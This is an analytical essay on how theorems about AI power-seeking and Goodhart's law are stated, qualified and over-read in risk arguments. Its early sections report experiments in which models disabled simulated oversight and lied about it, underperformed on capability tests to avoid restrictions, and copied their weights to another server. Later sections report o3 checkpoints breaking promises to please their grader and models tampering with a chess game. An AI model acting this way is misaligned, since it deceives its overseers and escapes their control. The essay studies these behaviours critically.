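In the loss-of-control section of the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) rely on experiments and tests for evidence and give no mathematical argument about power-seeking. They organise the section around three conditions for losing control of an AI system: it must have the necessary abilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere it can do damage.

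In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models did worse than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In a further study, a model copied code and weights to a new server when it had the opportunity. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and the researchers had presented these as the model's own.)

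Unlike the theorems, results like these concern trained systems. If a language model has already switched off its monitor, nobody has to argue that it is close enough to an optimal policy. But the experiments have conditions too. "At all costs" is an unusual instruction, the oversight was simulated, and a behaviour that appears once under pressure may be rare in ordinary use. Concluding that "AI disables its oversight" would over-read that experiment, much as concluding that "AI will seek power" over-reads the theorem.

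Bengio and colleagues mostly prevent this by putting the conditions in their subheadings, such as "Models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings". They add that models that showed such behaviour usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour would grow into a real risk of losing control. Experimental results go out of date much faster than theorems, and this was the position in early 2026.

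The informal argument still appears, in a much shorter form. It says that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people intend, "might" resist shutdown so that it can keep pursuing those goals. This is presented as a possibility, and no count of the goals that would lead to such resistance is cited to support it.

| Edition | What the mathematics suggests | The main limit |
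|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Many idealised agents would hinder control and seek power | Most of the research assumes a randomly chosen goal |
| January 2025 | Most ways to generalise from training lead to power-seeking | Some key models wrongly treat all those ways as equally likely |
| February 2026 | Nothing in the section on loss of control | None needed, since the evidence there is experimental |

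The 2026 section leaves out the argument based on the theorems without giving a reason, which is weaker than withdrawing it. The table may show experts gradually losing faith in the theorems, but the 2026 edition also had new lead writers, a narrower scope and many more experiments to report. The 2025 edition had said that experiments might eventually show whether the mathematical models were informative, and had also called for more realistic models.

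### Arguments that don't need the theorem

Removing a theorem from a report changes little if the theorem was only one item in a list of evidence. An argument for catastrophe is a series of steps from a premise to a conclusion, so it matters more which steps, if any, depend on the mathematics.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a long report by a philosopher who tried to write down a complete version of the argument and assign a probability to each premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists his premises beside its own related claims. Between them, they include these steps:

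- It will become possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
- Some systems that are both capable and misaligned will pursue power as a means to their ends.
- Taken together, these efforts will go far enough to disempower humanity for good.
- That would be an existential catastrophe.

The theorems don't bear on most of the items in this list. Whether such systems are affordable depends on engineering and money, whether power-seeking would succeed depends on what people do about it, and the last step is a value judgement.

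That leaves the second step, and the theorems don't match even that step well, because it is about *some* systems and they are about *most* reward functions. Either claim could be true without the other. Careful developers might never build a system with one of the many reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown. Or only one possible goal in a thousand might favour seeking power, and one company might still build a system with that goal.

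Carlsmith also says in his introduction that he aims to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization" and related concepts. Theorems about policies that maximise expected reward use such models, so if he succeeded, his argument doesn't depend on those theorems.

He mentioned the theorems in a talk on the same subject, after other considerations. He presented them as work that tries to formalise power-seeking by counting the options open to a system. He said that, for a large class of objectives, a system that optimises them has a strong reason to reach states with many more options. This summary keeps the important condition that the system is optimising, but it leaves out the symmetries, and most listeners will take "a large class" to mean objectives somebody might really use. Still, the rest of his argument does not depend on the theorems.

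One reader objected to even this brief mention, complaining that people in AI safety had praised the theorems highly although very few probably understood them. Besides raising the familiar problem with randomness, this reader wrote that the theorems don't apply in any state from which the agent can take a reversible action. That would exclude almost every situation a real robot is in, since it can nearly always step forward and then back. Turner's defence that shutdown is a special case applies here too. Another reader replied that overstated mathematics is a common complaint in fields that borrow from pure mathematics, including theoretical economics, and that the complaint is often justified.

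*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, is an argument about how present training methods could go wrong. The 2025 report, for which Mindermann was also the scientific lead, cites the paper several times, on flawed feedback, lessons that generalise badly, and systems that only appear well behaved. The paper isn't on the list of mathematical results about power-seeking. The report therefore uses it to support the earlier steps, in which a system ends up with a goal its developers didn't want. Those steps are about what training does and don't depend on any theorem about POWER. The coffee argument could then supply the next step, though it is vague about how many systems it covers.

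### Is a limit on optimisation necessary?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) gives mathematics a much larger role in its argument. It concludes that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For instance, a school judged on exam results may start teaching to the exam.

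The argument begins with two gaps, the first of which is between the objective developers write down and the model they get. Maier and colleagues divide this gap into three errors, using a standard decomposition from machine learning theory. The errors arise because no model of limited size can represent every possible solution, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. None can be negative, so the model matches its objective only if all three are zero, which never happens in practice.

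The second gap is between the written objective and what the developers wanted. Human preferences are vague and depend on context, so any explicit formula will leave something out. Few people would dispute either point, but a gap can be harmless, just as a kitchen scale that is always wrong by a gram is good enough for baking.

The theorems are there to show that the gap can become dangerous. Let M be the score that training pushes up and G the true value of a model to its developers. The discrepancy is

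ξ = M − G

Optimising harder means keeping a smaller and smaller fraction of models, those with the highest M. The question is what happens to G.

As a crude illustration, suppose developers have 1,000 candidate models. For 990 of them, the score equals the true value, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other ten each score 50 because of a loophole, but their true value is −50.

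| Developers keep | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 4.5 |
| The 500 with the highest scores | 6.4 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 3.6 |
| The 10 with the highest scores | −50 |

Choosing by score helps at first and then does harm. If the loophole had been harmless and added only 3 points to a model's score, the top ten would all have had true values of roughly 7 or more, and there would have been no reason to stop.

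Maier and colleagues cite two papers, one by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and a later one by Majka and El-Mhamdi, on which of these cases applies. The answer depends on how common extreme values are. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. If G has a heavier tail than ξ, the highest scores mostly belong to models that are in fact good, and optimisation remains useful. As the tail of ξ gets heavier relative to that of G, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in the worst case the expected value of G falls without limit.

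Written out as a theorem, a slogan and a missing premise, the argument looks like this:

- Theorem: for certain families of probability distributions, if the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail compared with the goal, then selecting harder on the score lowers the expected value of the goal.
- Slogan: a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI is necessary.
- Missing premise: the discrepancy in real AI systems has a tail like that, and developers will optimise far enough for it to matter. (For loss of control, the resulting failure also has to include resistance to correction.)

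Maier and colleagues know that they need the premise, and they defend it. They argue that preferences are complicated, so the discrepancy can grow in any of the many directions that the written objective leaves unconstrained, and is therefore unlikely to have the thinner tail. This is a reason to worry, but having many sources of error doesn't by itself make a tail heavy. When many small, independent errors add up, the total usually follows something close to a bell curve, which has thin tails. A few enormous errors, like the ten loopholes, would make the tail heavy, but whether such errors exist depends on the particular system.

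They also say that nobody can measure the tail, because nobody can write G down. This makes the premise as hard to support as it is to refute. In the abstract, they call the gaps "indistinguishable" from ones that lead to collapse, which would also make them indistinguishable from harmless ones.

G is also hard to reconcile with the section before it, where Maier and colleagues argue that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function and cite experiments in which people violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. G gives every model a number, and the argument depends on the shape of G's tail. It is fair to reply that G is a useful idealisation, but then somebody has to show that the conclusion still holds when people's preferences are as inconsistent as the experiments suggest.

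The theorems also describe the limit as the fraction of models kept shrinks towards zero, whereas the first part of the paper is about how training always stops short of the optimum. The two parts are compatible, since things could go wrong well before the limit, as they do in the table. But the theorems also don't show whether this happens at the level of optimisation that companies use.

Maier and colleagues use instrumental convergence to argue from a bad outcome to loss of control, and they say explicitly that this step depends on it. They cite Turner and colleagues as having formalised loss-of-control scenarios, which overstates the result because the theorem's model contains no people who could lose control. They note in half a sentence that Thorstad's paper disputes whether instrumental convergence is inevitable, but don't discuss his reasons.

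In the middle of this paper, Maier and colleagues say that the results on tails hold for "specific distributional families" and only "suggest" a more general rule. They call the harmful case a "plausible default". They leave the restriction to specific families out of the abstract and conclusion, the parts a policymaker with little time will read, and state there without qualification that a limit on optimisation is necessary. In the abstract they warn that without such a limit, further optimisation is liable to end in "predictable and irreversible loss of control".

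Even without the theorems, there is good evidence for the more modest argument that optimising hard for a flawed score can produce behaviour nobody wanted. An AI agent in a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. More recently, reasoning models that researchers had told to beat a chess program often tampered with the game once their reasoning indicated that they couldn't win fairly. These cases are a reason to test systems for loopholes and to be suspicious of very high scores.

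The theorems may also be a reason for a limit. If there is a breaking point ahead and nobody knows where, slowing down is sensible. But Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, so nobody can be sure a given limit is on the safe side of it. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of models. How large the margin should be, and what is worth giving up for it, depend on probabilities and trade-offs that the theorems don't cover.

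### "Definitive proof"

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, complained more broadly that people had mistaken a conceptual argument about AI risk for "definitive proof".

The complaint is partly fair to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, or at least to its abstract. It is much less fair to Carlsmith, who attached probabilities to his premises so that nobody would have to accept or reject the whole argument. People who hold the risk argument can also reply that they never needed a proof. The 2024 report describes experts who consider loss of control unlikely but still think it deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe.

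Invented numbers can illustrate how much a theorem matters to an argument like Carlsmith's. Suppose the argument has five premises, and someone gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has a probability of about 33%. If this person relied on the power-seeking theorems for one premise, then learned what the theorems assume and lowered that premise to 60%, the conclusion would drop to about 25%. That is a real change, and it would be larger for someone who had thought the theorems proved the premise, but it still leaves a one-in-four chance of catastrophe.

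## What have the authors taken back, and did the corrections travel?

Some of the harshest criticism of the power-seeking theorems comes from Alex Turner, lead author on the papers that proved them. Between 2022 and 2024 he said publicly, in increasingly strong terms, that the theorems have little to do with real AI systems, though he still considers the proofs correct.

### What Turner said

In 2022 Turner announced a sequel, written with Tadepalli, that replaced optimality with retargetability. He said he had been slow to write about it because he had become much more interested in shard theory, an account of how learning gives an agent its values. He also thought that the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided, and felt that sharing the new result would make this worse. Finally, he wrote that the first paper makes the "reward is the optimization target" mistake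 "super strongly". This is the mistake of assuming that a system trained on a reward will end up pursuing it. He thought the sequel made this mistake less, partly because it discusses learned policies.

He defended both papers in the same announcement. He found the theory beautiful, was proud of the first paper and thought it well written within its scope. He wrote that the sequel, unlike the first paper, had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. He also considered the first paper's "more doomy tone" about AI risk a strength, although by September 2024 he had added that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical side of alignment.

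On May 16, 2023, Turner added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He described its picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning as "cripplingly unrealistic" and expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had absorbed his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He recommended the sequel, which he said treats reward functions more realistically.

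Turner criticises the sequel more strongly in his 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, written for a retreat. He writes that the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists both papers. Less than a year earlier, he had been referring readers to one of them. The footnote is partly a joke, but the criticism in the passage it belongs to applies to any argument that infers what training will produce by counting possible functions.

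That passage concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well only so that it can pursue its own plans later. Some researchers had argued that training will probably produce schemers because many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who apply the same reasoning to a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. A vast number of functions get all 992 examples right but give arbitrary answers to the rest. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 20,000 of the remaining problems right. The trained network generalised to problems it had not seen, so training had not picked a function at random.

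The addition example casts doubt on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the learned goal is drawn at random from the goals that fit the training data. It doesn't directly refute them, because they draw from reward functions and the example is about whole tables of answers. But it shows how badly counting the candidates can mislead when training is much more likely to produce some than others.

Turner allows that counting settings of the network's parameters instead of functions might repair the argument, since many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Evan Hubinger, who defends counting arguments, replied that his arguments had always been about parameters or another formal measure of simplicity. Turner answered that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do the count, and that Hubinger had agreed.

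### What reward does in training

Turner's reason for changing his mind comes from how common training methods work. Once a program called a grader has scored an attempt, the training software adjusts the network's parameters, written θ. In simplified form, the adjustment is

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The step size is α, and the advantage A measures how much better the attempt scored than expected.

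Suppose a model tries the same sum four times and scores 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has −0.5 and becomes less likely. The scores affect how far the parameters move and in which direction, but the network doesn't normally receive them as input. The network may have learned arithmetic, a trick for spotting plausible answers, or a habit of guessing what the grader will accept, and all three earn the same scores if they lead to the same answers.

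Turner describes reward as chiselling circuits into the AI. Reward shapes the AI, but that doesn't imply the AI will want more reward.

This objection differs from the one about developers' choices because it would apply even if a developer did draw a reward function at random, so that the count of reward functions gave the right probabilities. The trained system still might not pursue the reward function it was trained on, and the optimal policy for that function could be a poor guide to what the system does in an unfamiliar situation. The theorems would apply to any system that behaved optimally everywhere, whatever it was pursuing. But training only rewards good behaviour in the situations it covers, and the worry about shutdown is mostly about other situations.

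Turner also tries to explain in the memo where the mistake came from. He objects to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that says reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. He finds similar wording in a 1996 work on reinforcement learning, and guesses that it goes back to control theorists of the 1950s, who reasonably described their own problems as minimising cost. If he is right, the engineer's goal came to be described as the machine's.

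He then claims that nobody has ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward, which is more than the equation can support. The equation shows that a system *need not* come to pursue reward, but it takes experiments to find out whether some systems do.

### Models that side with the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published such an experiment in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This is hard to detect because, if the grader rewards what the developers want, a model trying to please the grader behaves exactly like one trying to do what the developers want.

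To separate the two, they changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences swapped. They gave both copies the same job and compared them. They didn't put the grader's preference in the instructions because a capable model might have disbelieved it, or recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

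The models were checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
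| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's written reasoning often made its reasons explicit. The tendency to side with the grader over users or developers also rose on average across 14 coding tests during training, though the trend varied by test. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other without involving a grader. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86.

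These results are strong evidence against Turner's claim that no such system exists, at least if "seeking reward" includes acting on beliefs about what earns it. They don't contradict his account of the mechanism. Højmark and colleagues accept that account and cite him for the point that a model can keep earning high reward without having any concept of reward.

They also limit their claim. They treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a model may think about graders when writing code but not in ordinary conversation. Their definition includes a model that pleases the grader only as a means to something else. Because the run left out safety training, the figures don't describe a finished product.

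*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect didn't appear. One training-course project on a different model is not enough to overturn the o3 results, but it is enough to show that the claim "reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers" also needs a condition.

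### When training favours reward-seeking

Several researchers have tried to work out what that condition might be. They start from roughly the mechanism Turner described, in which training makes whatever led to reward more common, and ask when this makes thinking about reward more common too.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's frequency to how closely the trait is associated with success. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. Another trait still became more common when it tended to accompany high quality, and less common when it tended to accompany low quality. A trait absent from all the available actions could not spread.

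As a rough illustration, suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 75% of the time and the others 50%. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises to 27% after one round and 56% after four, even though nobody has rewarded the model for that thinking.

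*Physics of RL* uses a different toy model to study when reward becomes the optimization target, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes this more likely. The intuition is that a trick for one kind of puzzle is reinforced only on that kind, whereas working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. In the model, reward-seeking thoughts that start out very rare can still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

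Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which Teun van der Weij and colleagues published on December 3, 2026, offers a general framework for measuring these pressures and testing arguments about them against real training runs. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The difference between o3 and Olmo might partly reflect how varied their training was, though that is only a guess.

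Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as just one of a family of motivations that would do about equally well in training. It also says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, since some techniques can help well-intentioned motivations do almost as well.

This restores part of the picture that Turner rejected, because reinforcement learning now seems able to produce systems that act on predictions about what will be rewarded. But it gives the theorems very little support. A model that acts to win its grader's approval has one particular goal, and a count of all possible reward functions doesn't help predict how it will pursue that goal. If it predicts that the grader will reward accepting shutdown, it has a reason to accept shutdown. The newer frameworks are also meant to measure which traits training favours, whereas the count is informative only if training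 doesn't strongly favour any.

The o3 results matter more for the argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose agent investigates where its reward comes from and then takes control of the source. Critics had objected that trained systems need not care about reward at all, but the late o3 checkpoint apparently did, in some tasks. This is still far from showing that such a system would take control of its reward source. Højmark and colleagues mention that a reward-seeker might, in the limit, try to seize the reward process, but they measured broken promises and coding style.

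### Ways of taking something back

Turner still defends his narrow technical claims, so his statements are not a retraction. He corrected a specific error by adding disclaimers about reward to the first paper, and left the rest alone. When he calls a result "practically irrelevant", he is closer to narrowing the claim than withdrawing it. The theorem remains true of idealised agents, but he no longer offers it as information about real ones. He moved to shard theory partly because he lost interest, which is no evidence against the theorem.

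A commenter on the sequel's announcement made a more technical correction. The sequel compares options by which one a decision procedure favours under most settings, and the commenter showed that such comparisons can form a cycle. The numbers here measure how strongly a procedure favours each of three options under three settings.

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
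| Option B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Option C | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A beats B in two settings out of three, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, the same cycle as among the three company directors. So "favoured under most settings" can't be read as a ranking of the options, though that is a natural way to read it. The commenter suspected that Turner and Tadepalli already knew this, since they prove only a limited version of transitivity, and thought the problem doesn't affect the main results about power-seeking. The person who replied called the point a nice contribution, and no theorem changed.

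The other authors have mostly narrowed or clarified their formal results. Alfonseca and colleagues did so in most respects in their 2021 version, and Cohen did so in the comments on his essay. Russell helped write the 2024 paper on the partially observable off-switch game, which proves a limit on the earlier result. Fields normally revise results this way, and anyone searching for work on the off-switch game is likely to find both papers.

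None of the other authors has gone as far as Turner. He writes for himself, and his co-authors don't appear to have publicly endorsed or disputed his verdict. The slogan about expected utility has no agreed theorem behind it for anyone to take back.

### Where a reader would find the corrections

Turner published his second thoughts where he had published his explanations, mostly in blog posts.

| What he said | Where he said it | Who could easily miss it |
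|---|---|---|
| The first paper treats reward as the target | Announcement of the sequel in 2022, with disclaimers in an updated version of the paper | Readers of the 2021 conference version |
| The post is practically irrelevant to alignment | Top of the original blog post, May 2023 | Readers of the paper, whose January 2023 version came out earlier |
| He misdirected thousands of hours | The 2024 memo | Readers of either paper or the original post |

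The May 2023 note is prominent in the original post, but Turner left the text below it largely unchanged. The post still concludes that avoiding shutdown is convergently instrumental in any MDP that represents a real-world task and contains a shutdown state. This conclusion is much broader than the theorem, and readers have to decide for themselves whether it is one of the "narrow technical claims" that Turner calls correct. An older note further down, from July 2021, explains that the theorems no longer need one of the post's assumptions and that the post describes the paper's sixth version.

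Turner opens the copy on his own website with a different note, where he writes that treating reward functions as specifying goals is a misconception that can seriously damage your ability to understand how AI works. That note gives his reason, and the one on the other copy also includes his verdict.

A verdict like this is harder to record in the paper itself, because journals and conferences have procedures for errors and misconduct but no standard notice for an author who thinks a correct result doesn't matter much. Turner did what he could by revising the preprint, and he described the revised version as "at least passable".

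People have continued to cite the theorem. The full *International AI Safety Report* cited it in January 2025, twenty months after Turner's note, and Tarsney and *Take Goodhart Seriously* cited it the same year. Thorstad was still arguing against the theorems in June 2026. These four works all discuss risk arguments at length, so they are not a representative sample. A proper count would include the many papers that cite the theorem only once, as part of a list in the first paragraph.

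The caveats in these works are mostly about random goals and special environments, which other philosophers and researchers had raised in their own papers. Turner's objection about reward appears less often. The 2025 report comes close to it in warning that researchers don't understand the "goals" of AI systems well. Højmark and colleagues state it outright and credit him. His explanation of what reward does seems to have spread more widely than his judgement on the theorems, perhaps because he gave it a separate essay that people could cite.

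It is still reasonable to cite the theorem after May 2023 for a fact about optimal policies and ignore the note, since Turner's opinion of a proof doesn't affect whether it is valid. But anyone who cites it as evidence about trained systems has to address the reason he gave, whether or not they mention him.

The phrase "practically irrelevant to alignment" is also easy to quote, and people can over-read it as easily as the theorem. Turner says in the memo that he isn't arguing that alignment is easy or discussing systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents. A commenter asked about that case, describing an AI trained on outcomes for an extremely long time until it learns to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. The reply, evidently Turner's, was that this could be a very bad idea ("You train for agency, you might well get agency"), though it still wasn't obvious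 to him that it would lead to doom by default. Højmark and colleagues report that the leading companies are scaling up reinforcement learning massively, so the case he set aside in 2024 is now much closer to ordinary practice.

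## Were authors, readers or incentives mainly responsible?

When a theorem turns into a slogan, the fault could lie with the people who proved it, the people who repeated it, or the rewards that encouraged both. The three explanations make different predictions:

- If authors are mainly responsible, the broad claim should already be in the title, the abstract, the press release or a talk, and people who repeat it will be quoting fairly accurately.
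- If readers are, the caveat should be in the paper and should disappear when somebody else cites it.
- If incentives are, the same thing should happen with different authors, with reassuring results as well as alarming ones, and in other fields where people face similar pressures.

These predictions can all be true at once. A paper with a sweeping title and a careful conclusion fits the first two, and its authors and readers may have been responding to the same rewards.

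### The cases side by side

The case about control has two rows because it involved two arguments. Nobody has measured what anyone gained, so the last column lists only who could have benefited.

| Result | Where the broad wording first appeared | Was the caveat in print? | Who dropped it | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking theorems | The 2019 version of the paper | Not in 2019, but by 2021 | The authors in their titles, then some people who cited them | People arguing that AI is dangerous |
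| Containment proof | The paper's title | Yes, in the 2021 version | The authors in the title, then a press office and headline writers | The authors' institutes and news sites |
| Six assumptions about reward | News headlines | Yes, in the paper, the university's announcement and a tweet | Headline writers | News sites |
| Expected utility theorem | Omohundro's 2008 talk | Yes, as axioms of the original theorem | Omohundro, then other essayists | People predicting how advanced AI will behave |
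| Off-switch game | *Human Compatible* | Yes, in the paper and elsewhere in the book | Russell, in the book's summaries | Supporters of Russell's approach |

Authors bear the most responsibility. In three of the table's five rows, someone who helped prove the result also published the broad version of it. CSER also complained that the containment paper's conclusions were "not clearly explained".

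Only the argument about reward clearly fits the explanation that readers were responsible. The expected utility theorem is harder to classify because Omohundro was both a reader and an author. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stated their axioms, so the fault lies with Omohundro as their reader, but later writers took the claim from him.

The off-switch game is the best evidence in the table for incentives, because the result is reassuring and people still cited it without its conditions. But it is only one case, and people may have left the conditions out because short sentences have less room for them, whether or not anyone gained from the omission. Showing that incentives matter would require evidence that people drop more conditions when they have more to gain.

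The table also includes only results that became slogans. It omits any theorems that authors summarised carefully and nobody exaggerated, so it can't show how often careful writing prevents exaggeration.

### Press releases and the news

Health research has much better data. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and 668 news stories. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it claimed more than the journal article did. For example, a release might say that wine causes cancer when the article reported only that wine drinkers have higher cancer rates.

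| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims from correlations | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal or other non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Going by these percentages and the number of stories in each group, roughly seven in ten of the stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a release that had already exaggerated. In the rest, journalists added the exaggeration. Scientists usually help draft these releases and approve them, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible.

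The study is observational, so it cannot rule out that a press officer and a journalist may have independently made the same mistake because the journal article's wording encourages exaggeration. It also uses the article as the baseline, so it doesn't count exaggeration in the article itself. By this method, a headline saying that nobody can contain a superintelligence would count as a faithful report of a paper called *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*.

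People who exaggerate to get news coverage may gain little from it. Of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage either. Releases that qualified their causal claims got coverage 69% of the time, against 51% for those that didn't, although few releases had caveats. Sumner and colleagues still blame competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to produce more in less time, but they didn't measure the effect of either.

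Habits can also change. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported such a change in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*. The timing doesn't prove that the earlier study caused the reduction, but the reduction suggests that universities can compete for attention while overstating their results less.

### Citations

Misquotation happens in every field, so a few bad citations to an alignment theorem need no special explanation. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 citations in medical papers against their sources. They estimated that 16.9% of the citations were wrong in some way and that in 8.0% the source did not support the claim at all. The error rate has not improved since the 1980s, and prestigious journals were only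 slightly better than others.

At that rate, a theorem with 300 citations would have about 50 wrong ones, 24 of them seriously wrong. Finding 50 over-readings in 300 citations of the power-seeking theorems would therefore suggest that alignment researchers make citation errors about as often as doctors do. The rate is only a rough guide, because it varied a great deal between studies. Baethge and Jergas also point out that many errors are innocent and come from time pressure or misunderstanding.

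Citations can omit a condition that the original stated, as happened with a five-sentence letter about painkillers published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. The letter, which the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints, reported only four cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received narcotics. In 2017 Leung and colleagues published an analysis of the 608 articles that had cited it. According to The Washington Times (2017), 491 of them did not mention that the patients were in hospital, and over 70% cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare.

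A reader needed about a minute to find the missing condition, but the letter's authors had made the mistake easy by titling it "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", which doesn't mention hospitals. The power-seeking theorems also appeared under a broad title with their conditions in the text, but readers need far longer than a minute to understand those conditions.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the whole network of citations for the claim that beta amyloid, a protein involved in Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in patients with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations. Four papers with supporting data received 94% of the citations to experimental evidence, while six papers with data that weakened or contradicted the claim received 6%. A single review article with no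 new data was part of 63% of the citation chains.

Greenberg also found hypotheses that later papers presented as fact without any new experiment. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it while stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. The expected utility slogan developed in much the same way, through Omohundro's restatement of the theorem.

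Greenberg chose one claim in his own specialty, so his figures may not be typical. But *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar pattern in surgery. In a citation network built from 51 follow-up studies of an operation for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, an article questioning the operation was cited only twice.

Language models now do some of this reading, and they make similar mistakes. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied the questions behind 40 newly accepted papers. The models presented an earlier paper as a near match in 43 cases and were wrong in 34 of them. When Zyskind had the models check those papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 claims. Language models have no grants or promotions at stake, which is some reason to think that people might also overstate sources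 without any incentive. It is not a strong reason, because the models learned to write from people who did have careers to think about.

### Bold writing in machine learning

Complaints about theorems used for show predate the disputes over power-seeking. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, borrowed the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they are connected. One example is the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. It includes a theorem about convex problems, which have no misleading low points where the method could get stuck, although the paper is mainly about problems that aren't convex. The proof also turned out to be wrong. Another example is the "no free lunch" theorem, which people often cite to justify methods without guarantees,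 though it doesn't rule out methods that have them.

They also criticise technical terms with suggestive everyday meanings, such as "curiosity" and "fear" for parts of a learning method. POWER, which came a year later, is the same kind of term. An author who uses such a term carefully throughout can still mislead readers who know only its everyday meaning.

Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him a paper needed more equations because reviewers would find it more convincing. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field's rapid growth left it short of experienced reviewers, and that press attention and investors reward exaggeration. They label these explanations speculation. Their examples, several from their own papers, show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

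Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, later measured part of it. A bold abstract may simply describe a strong result, so they compared abstracts based on the same work. For each of 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, they had a language model write 30 abstracts from the paper's methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. A second model compared the real abstract with each of these, and they used the comparisons to score its boldness. In a separate check, people agreed with the second model's choices 88% of the time.

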